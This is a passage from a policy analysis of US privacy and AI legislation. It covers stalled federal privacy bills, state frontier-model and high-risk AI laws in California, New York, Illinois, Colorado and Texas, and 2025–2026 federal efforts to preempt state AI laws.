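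Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the enforcement rules. People could not have sued until two years after the law took effect, and companies could still have used arbitration clauses to keep many adults out of court. Cantwell never scheduled a markup. She and Pelosi could each have stopped the bill alone, whatever the committee vote.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired Energy and Commerce, released a joint successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that the bill borrowed heavily from the ADPPA but would let people sue immediately and opt out of some decisions made by algorithms. It met Cantwell's main objection, but it would also have replaced state laws such as Illinois's biometric data law, according to *Federal privacy law highly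 unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026).

Republican leaders disliked the private right of action. To win them over, the drafters removed the civil-rights protections and the algorithm provisions in June, and civil-rights groups then turned against the bill. McMorris Rodgers canceled the markup on June 27, minutes before it was due to start. The cancellation also delayed KOSA, which was on the same agenda. McMorris Rodgers retired the following January.

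### The Republican bill of 2026

Brett Guthrie, the next chair of Energy and Commerce, set up a working group of Republicans in February 2025. Its bill, known as the SECURE Data Act, came out in April 2026 and lists nine sponsors, all Republicans (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026). The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data. The bill includes no private right of action, and officials would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before taking action against it.

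The technology policy think tank ITIF supports the bill, arguing in *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal* (2026) that it draws on a consensus among states run by both parties about what a privacy law should contain. Testifying for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Fitzgerald (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026) counters that technology companies drafted the model many of those states copied, and that the federal bill would be weaker than the weakest state law.

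The evidence supports a milder version of that criticism. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds that the bill most resembles narrow laws such as those of Kentucky and Tennessee. It requires no assessment of risky uses of data, an omission it shares with only three states' laws. But it limits data collection to disclosed purposes, which Iowa and Utah do not, and it would create a national register of data brokers. It would therefore give new rights to people in states with no general privacy law and take some away from people in Maryland or California.

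At a House hearing on June 3, the parties disagreed on whether that was a good trade. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), two Republicans also questioned how consent would work. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get permission before sharing anyone's data, a stricter rule than the bill's. According to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026), a separate bill on financial data would give banks "a consequential bargain."

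The SECURE Data Act was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026), and it does not appear to have had a markup since. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association told Quinlan that the chance of a general privacy law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small." One privacy measure, a register of data brokers, passed the House in June as part of the KIDS Act.

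### Preemption and the right to sue

The same two disputes came up in every privacy bill. Companies wanted federal law to bar states from setting stricter rules, and consumer groups wanted individuals to have the right to sue. The 2022 bill included both provisions as a compromise, but the 2026 bill includes only the limit on state rules.

Besides setting a floor or a ceiling, Congress can preempt most state laws but list the ones that survive, or leave the decision to a federal agency (Linebaugh 2025, Congressional Research Service). The SECURE Data Act uses one of the broadest wordings and would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said this would remove Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data, California's system for deleting a person's data from all brokers in a single request, and state laws on breach notices. The law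 firm Paul, Weiss says in *The SECURE Data Act* that the bill could also block many lawsuits after data breaches. Courts would have to decide which state laws it overrides, one by one, as they did with spam.

Fitzgerald calls a federal ceiling "an aberration" in privacy and consumer protection, and lists eight federal privacy laws that let states go further. The CAN-SPAM Act is an exception, and one of the eight, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also bars states from regulating several of its subjects. Fitzgerald is broadly right, since most older privacy laws are floors and did not lead to a confusing mass of state rules. But those laws cover narrow subjects such as video rentals and driving records, while a general privacy law affects almost every business. Supporters of a ceiling have a better argument in the 28 states without a general privacy law, where a federal bill would be a clear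 improvement.

California has continued to defend its own rules against bills from both parties. In 2026 the head of the state's privacy agency planned a trip to Washington to ask lawmakers to remove the override of state law, PYMNTS reported. California has 52 of the 435 House seats, so a bill that loses most of the state's delegation has to find nearly all its votes elsewhere.

Congress used to be more willing to let individuals sue. In 1991 it banned most junk faxes and let recipients sue for at least $500 per fax. Other laws from 1994 or earlier, covering credit reports, cable television, video rentals and driving records, also let individuals sue for set amounts. Companies now argue against such lawsuits by citing Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, which lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case under that law. The compromise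 in the ADPPA and APRA mostly limited people to recovering their actual losses and getting court orders to stop violations, which would have made such settlements much smaller.

If people can't sue, only officials can enforce their rights under a privacy law. If a company ignores one person's request to delete their data, the FTC is unlikely to open a case. Under the 45-day rule, a company that had secretly sold drivers' locations for years could avoid a penalty by stopping once officials wrote to it.

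### What differs for AI

A broad AI bill resembles a privacy bill more than a spam bill. It would affect most industries and have to deal with strong laws in a few states, and the House and Senate commerce committees would again handle much of the work. An override of state laws "relating to" AI would reach even further than an override of state privacy laws, because states have passed AI laws on subjects as different as election ads and children's chatbots.

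State chatbot laws are spreading faster than general privacy laws did, reaching at least 14 states in under two years, while privacy laws took eight years to reach 22. Companies may ask for a federal rule sooner as a result, but the spam and privacy cases suggest that the number of state laws matters less than whether complying with any of them nationwide would require a company to change its product. A state ban on companion chatbots for minors might require such a change, but a duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human would not, because a company can add the same notice everywhere.

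Free speech is a larger obstacle for AI bills than for spam or breach-notice laws. Courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and requiring a breach notice doesn't restrict speech, so Congress could regulate both with little First Amendment risk. Many AI bills, by contrast, regulate satire, political messages or what a chatbot may say to a teenager.

AI also changes faster than email did, which makes a permanent federal ceiling on state laws riskier. Congress has never substantially rewritten the CAN-SPAM Act, so states have spent more than two decades under a rule from 2003. Congress could instead let the ceiling expire, as in a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The main privacy bills had no time limit, and including one might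 make a ceiling easier for states like California to accept.

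## What the states have enacted

States have moved first on nearly every AI subject that Congress has considered. They passed laws on sexual deepfakes, cloned voices, election deepfakes and companion chatbots, and Congress has since passed a law only on sexual deepfakes. California, New York and Illinois also regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, which no federal statute does.

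A state is likely to act before Congress partly because there are fifty states. The history of spam, data-breach and privacy legislation suggests that Congress has about a 3 percent chance of passing a law on such a subject in a given year. If each state had the same chance and acted independently, at least one would pass a law in 78 percent of years, so some state would usually come first even if no state were quicker than Congress. The share of AI bills that states pass, and the number of states that follow the first one, are better evidence of how quickly states act than which government acted first.

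### How many AI bills pass

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, publishes the longest comparable series. Its figure for 2023 comes from *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and its figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. For 2026, the table's number of bills comes from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups. The number of laws comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), by Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

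| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws as a share of bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 | No comparable figure | |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | 109 by July 1 | Incomplete |

The enactment rate fell in 2025 because the number of bills nearly doubled while the number of laws rose by 45 percent. The legislative calendar exaggerates the fall. Most state legislatures begin a two-year session in an odd-numbered year, so a bill introduced in 2025 could still pass in 2026, and some 2024 laws began as bills in 2023.

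Two other trackers report similar totals for 2025. Babwah Brennen counted 159 laws, and Stanford HAI counted 150, including only bills whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". The National Conference of State Legislatures gave a lower figure, about 100 measures in 38 states, according to the Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader*.

Many of these laws place no requirements on AI companies and instead set up study groups, update criminal codes or govern how state agencies use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 such bills in 42 states in 2025, of which 20, or nearly 10 percent, passed. That is still more than three times the 2.6 percent of bills in Congress that become law, even though Congress has two years to pass them.

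State legislatures generally pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does on any subject, so most of this gap has little to do with AI. In most states a simple majority can pass a bill, and one party often holds the governorship and both chambers, so it doesn't need the other party's votes. Babwah Brennen found that only 32 percent of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31 percent of those enacted in early 2026 had sponsors from both parties. In Congress, a bill with sponsors from only one party would normally fall short of the filibuster threshold.

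In the first half of 2026, 29 states passed AI laws, down from 39 in the same period a year earlier. Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure on the states may have had some effect, though he found no clear link with party control or with the federal broadband money at stake. Legislative calendars could also account for up to four states of the ten-state drop, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

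Stanford HAI counted 20 AI laws in California in 2025, 12 in Texas and 10 in New York, together more than a quarter of the national total. From 2016 to 2025, California passed 62, more than twice as many as any other state, while Missouri and Rhode Island passed none.

### Which subjects pass most often

States passed more laws on deepfakes than on any other AI subject in 2025. MultiState counted 67, almost half of the year's AI laws. It also counted 28 laws that put duties on private companies, mostly in a single industry or for a single use. Among introduced bills, however, the most common theme was government's own use of AI, with 223 bills, according to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*.

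Companion chatbots were the most active subject in 2026, with 14 new laws by July. States also passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska restricted the use of AI to charge customers different prices. But Babwah Brennen reports the "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats a protected group unfairly.

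IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found lawmakers turning from omnibus bills to narrower rules for chatbots, health systems and pricing. Engine, a tracker whose members would have to follow the rules, reached the same conclusion. Broad bills have done badly in the states too, and the ones that became law changed a great deal before they passed.

### California: one veto and one signature

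California first tried to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, with SB 1047, a bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need about 46 days to do that much computing.

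California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it by a large majority in August 2024.

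Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar criticism, that as training methods improve, a fixed threshold could cover ordinary models while missing smaller ones that reach dangerous capabilities more efficiently.

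Newsom then commissioned a report from academic experts, which in June 2025 proposed safety frameworks, transparency and whistleblower protections. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around the same ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

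A startup with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish a short report on the model, but it would not need a framework. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that uses someone else's model to screen loan applicants would have no duties under the law, because it did not train the model.

SB 53 covers extreme harms. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the thresholds as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the law also covers a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and liability for harm, leaving developers a duty to publish promises and keep them. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

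A company can therefore satisfy much of the law by following a weak framework. Supporters of this approach accept that risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

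Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it in the new year, a common practice in New York. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, limited "large frontier developer" to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). They also removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. In effect, the amendments replaced most of the act's text with California's.

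Illinois then passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law closely follows those of California and New York but adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, a requirement both states dropped from their final texts. Duball and White, in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, thought the Illinois law might be the most stringent of the three.

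| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Nearly the same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Same | Same |
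| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Right of individuals to sue | None for harm from a model | None for harm from a model | None | None |
| Position in early December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 |

The audit survived partly because of OpenAI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the three states' common framework as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The lead time of about 18 months probably also helped. Few firms can yet audit a frontier model, and a 2028 start gives them time to learn and AI companies time to seek changes.

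Connecticut adopted this model's whistleblower protection but left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced frontier bills, but in October AEI still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier laws. All three have Democratic governors and legislatures, so these laws have not yet spread across party lines the way the chatbot laws have.

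### Colorado's high-risk systems

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first broad state AI law. It regulated systems according to their use, regardless of model size. It classed a system as "high-risk" if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

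Anyone who built or used such a system had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies using one also had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's impact every year, tell people before using it to help decide their case, and offer an appeal to a human where possible. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked lawmakers to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

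Colorado legislators tried to narrow the state's AI Act in 2025 but could not agree on how, so they postponed it to June 30, 2026. xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) credits a bipartisan legislative committee with the replacement, and links the committee's work to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay its own AI Act.

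Colorado's 2024 AI act never came into force. Governor Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and the new law takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law also drops the impact assessments.

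Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants, and a recruiter rejects everyone in the bottom half. The 2024 act would have required the company to study, before anyone complained, whether the ranking disadvantaged older applicants or women, and to reduce any such effect. The 2026 law requires the company to tell applicants about the software, keep records and provide human review. An applicant who suspects bias would have to bring a claim under ordinary employment discrimination law, probably without an impact assessment to use as evidence.

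Legislators passed the smaller version with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The remaining duties are cheaper to meet, and a company can tell when it has met them much more easily than it can predict whether a court would consider its efforts against discrimination "reasonable".

### Texas and the states that copied Colorado

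Three other states considered bills similar to Colorado's, but none enacted one in that form. Connecticut's Senate passed broad bills in 2024 and 2025, but the House did not vote on either after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first draft of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, from December 2024, included rules for high-risk systems. The version that passed in June 2025 (HB 149) dropped most duties on private companies, Stanford HAI found. It applies to anyone who develops or uses AI in Texas, with no threshold for revenue or computing power, but it forbids only a short list of deliberate acts. These include building AI to push people toward self-harm or violence, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce child sexual abuse material.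 Evidence that a system treats one group worse is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies first get 60 days to fix a violation.

The Texas law applies broadly but imposes light duties, while the frontier laws impose heavier duties on very few companies. No state has yet put into effect a broad law that includes a duty to prevent harm. Colorado enacted one but repealed it before any company had to comply.

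California has enacted narrow laws that resemble parts of Colorado's act. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, which stops California employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. He had vetoed a similar bill the year before. Unions sponsored the new one, and the state's chamber of commerce argued that its definitions were too broad, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Another California law signed that day imposes a duty close to the one Colorado gave up, but only on companies that make software for medical decisions. They must make a reasonable effort to limit any bias they know of or could foresee, according to Newsom's office in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

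Lawmakers have also tried to get outside scrutiny of AI without writing detailed rules. With SB 813 and AB 1405, California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a system for independent organizations to verify AI systems. It is not yet clear whether many companies will use it.

These state laws rarely give individuals a right to sue. Among the main California technology bills of 2026, WilmerHale found only one that created a new private right of action, a law on children's chatbots. State sponsors usually left enforcement to officials, which avoided one of the two disputes that have blocked federal privacy bills. The other dispute, over preemption, did not arise because a state cannot preempt its neighbors' laws.

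### How much the states copy one another

States commonly copy one another's AI legislation, often openly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, warned its members in *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that legislators "often borrow or mimic" other states' ideas. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the Illinois act as modeled on those of California and New York. MultiState found that the three laws have almost identical definitions, requirements and enforcement.

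Copying also makes later bills easier to pass, because a company that already publishes a safety framework for California has little to gain from fighting the same requirement in Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) makes a similar point about a "de facto" national standard. But the version that spread was the one a governor had already agreed to sign. Colorado's act inspired just as many bills, but they failed.

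Groups disagree about how much the laws differ overall. In its 2026 review, released on December 1, the association found AI bills in nearly every state that held a session and complained of increasingly fragmented requirements (CCIA, 2026). Engine says a startup with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, reviewed state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found an emerging consensus that could serve as a template for a federal law.

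The burden of complying with differing state AI laws depends on the type of law. The frontier laws are nearly uniform, and the companies they cover can easily afford to comply. Laws on pricing, insurance, hiring and chatbots vary more and reach smaller companies, but there are not many of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* found 27 state laws with implications for private AI developers and users from 2023 to 2025, in only 14 states. In a given state, a startup in those years was therefore more likely to face no AI law than a conflicting one.

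### Enforcement so far

States have had little time to enforce their AI laws. Of the broad laws, only California's SB 53 and the Texas act were in force in 2026, both since January. The New York, Illinois and Colorado laws will have their first full year in 2027.

Enforcement of the frontier laws will also depend heavily on what companies disclose. To show that a developer broke its own safety framework, California's attorney general would need evidence from an incident report, a whistleblower or an investigation. Illinois will also have auditors' reports starting in 2028. An attorney general can also decline to enforce a law that the legislature is about to replace, as Colorado's did.

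## Attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

As states passed more AI laws, technology companies and the Trump administration pressed Congress to override them. Republicans have tried this through a budget bill, through the annual defense bill and by offering children's safety rules in exchange, and all three attempts failed. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration has relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold money.

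### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

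Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. Under that procedure, senators can strike any provision that has only an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. A ban on state AI laws had no obvious budget effect, so Ted Cruz rewrote it to require states to pause their AI laws if they wanted a share of a new $500 million federal fund for AI infrastructure.

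The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the new wording also put at risk a $42.45 billion broadband program whose money the government had not yet released. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added to that suspicion by saying that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a condition on one optional fund would not do. The Senate parliamentarian allowed the revised clause to stay in the bill.

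Marsha Blackburn opposed the moratorium because it threatened state laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act on cloned voices. She argued that Congress should not block states from protecting people until it had passed a law like the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), as Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* recounts. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety and likeness laws. She withdrew her support a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

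The vote count makes the opposition look larger than it was, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. But with Democrats united against the moratorium, four Republican defections were enough to remove it. An ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes, so the moratorium failed under the easiest procedure available to its sponsors.

### The defense bill

In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal AI standard and suggested putting it in the defense bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add it, and Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose preemption. By early December Scalise had accepted that the defense bill was the wrong place for it, and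 the final text left it out.

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill helps it pass when few powerful members oppose it. Democrats, whose votes the defense bill needed in the Senate, opposed the proposal to override state AI laws, as did Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Leaders had little reason to endanger the defense bill for it.

### The December 2025 executive order

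Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, days after the defense bill's text came out. It gave instructions to several agencies.

| Who had to act | What Trump ordered | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Task force created January 9; the department has backed xAI in two lawsuits |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws by March 11 | No list appears to have come out by the deadline |
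| Commerce and other agencies | Withhold certain grants from states with such laws | No sign by mid-June that any state had lost money |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure rule that would override state ones | No such rule appears to be in force |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain how the federal ban on deception applies to state laws that alter AI's "truthful outputs" | Proposed statement published in July |
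| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws | Framework released March 20 |

The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful, but it still has to persuade a judge. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a slow sequence in which Commerce identifies a law, the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction.

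The funding threat concerned the same broadband program that had featured in the moratorium fight. It put at risk the "non-deployment" money, which is left over after states have paid to build networks. That money had grown to more than $20 billion because the administration cut construction spending, according to *New BEAD* on POTs and PANs, a broadband consultant's blog. The order makes states with onerous laws ineligible "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That limit matters because Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on money it appropriates. About 160 state legislators from both parties asked Commerce to release the funds, Telecompetitor reported.

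In its proposed statement, the FTC argues that a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC). Colorado had already repealed the provision, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) noted. Noah Kenney, a consultant who commented on the proposal, told Stateline its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". EFF (2026) and other civil-liberties groups told the agency that it could not override state laws that Congress had left in place, and that policing the accuracy of AI answers would violate the First Amendment. Their argument about the FTC's authority is strong because the agency was relying on a general ban on deceptive business practices that has long coexisted with state consumer laws.

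### The lawsuits

The Justice Department's first case concerned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law that Trump's order named. xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and the department moved to join the suit on April 24. In a press release, the department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

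Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Legislators replaced the act in May, and no court appears to have ruled on the equal protection argument.

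In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on nudify tools (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On September 4 the judge refused to block it, mainly because of xAI's delay, and found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favored the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

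The Minnesota case also weakened a White House promise about the order. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images fits that description. The case gave groups deciding whether to trust a narrow preemption clause some reason for doubt.

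### Pressure on state legislators

The administration has had more success with Republican state legislators than with judges. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier models failed in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable". AI bills in Louisiana also stalled after the White House threatened the state's broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. The same tactic had worked in 2025, when a California legislator withdrew a bill requiring $15 internet plans because it put $1.86 billion in broadband funds at risk.

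The order did little to deter other states. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois passed its frontier law with almost no opposition. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent." The pressure had limits even in Utah, where Fiefia went on to defeat a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

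### The June 2026 offer

By spring, the White House could not get the votes it needed for preemption alone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that the White House was offering to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in exchange for overriding some state AI laws. Blackburn, who led the talks for the Senate, had helped defeat the moratorium because Congress had not passed KOSA, and the offer addressed that objection. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and a legislative victory would help her campaign.

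The difficulty was how much state law the deal would override. Blackburn's office described "subject-matter" preemption, limited to the topics that the federal bills covered, and denied that it was a blanket override. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that White House staff outlined a broader override to child-safety groups, which included state rules on age verification, parental consent and children's use of chatbots. A White House official said the administration had taken no position on the proposals. Some coverage described a three-year block on state laws, but Axios attributed the three-year limit to a separate House proposal.

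Either a narrow or a broad override of state laws would leave someone dissatisfied. A deal that overrode only state laws on the subjects of KOSA and NO FAKES would preserve California's safety rules for frontier models, so AI developers would gain little, while parents' groups would lose the state children's laws they had fought for. A deal broad enough to remove California's frontier law would please developers, but the package contained no federal frontier rules to replace it.

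Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that under a broad override "you're going to preempt far more than what you protect". He wanted the override to match the federal law's protections. Maria Cantwell objected to the trade itself, saying in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), "Certainly we don't need to tie it to bad AI policy."

Some supporters of preemption also objected to the concessions it would require. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, called the deal "a Pyrrhic victory" that would take away Americans' freedom to speak online, and urged the administration to reject it.

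Meta made the most notable reversal, dropping its opposition to KOSA in mid-June after reports that the package would include preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, which could shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. This helped the bill's prospects but alarmed some of its supporters. One advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that Meta's change "makes me very concerned that it's a KOSA that I wouldn't want".

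Axios reported in late June that the White House was divided over how far preemption should go. House leaders meanwhile passed their own children's package without a duty of care. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Trump met Cruz, Blackburn and other Republican senators on July 20 about an AI package that included the Senate's KOSA. The two chambers had only 33 shared working days left that year. Cruz told Trump that the package could not pass the Senate, and the deal collapsed. As of early December, no federal law had overridden state AI laws.

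### The case for one national rule

The administration's main argument is about cost. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, quotes Trump's warning of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on startups. Trump also argues that the United States cannot accept delays while competing with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

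Supporters of overriding state laws also object to letting one large state decide for everyone. Two Republican House members asked the administration to act against New York's RAISE Act because it made the state a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reported. Some Democrats share the concern. When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act in 2024, he urged Congress to replace differing state laws with a federal one.

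The better argument for overriding state AI laws is that one state shouldn't set rules for people in others, rather than that differing laws cost companies too much. People in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators, yet companies often apply California's rules everywhere. The cost argument depends on state laws conflicting, and the frontier AI laws hardly conflict, so it applies mainly to startups that face different state rules on hiring, pricing and chatbots.

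### The case for leaving states free

Opponents answer that Congress has proposed removing state protections without replacing them. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop the moratorium in June 2025, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had already made the same request. DeSantis called preemption a subsidy to large technology companies.

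Many of these officials also want federal regulation, as long as it sets a minimum that states can exceed. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, preserve state laws and let the states enforce the federal rules, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Keith Ellison, the state's Democratic attorney general, said the government regulates everything from aircraft to aspirin.

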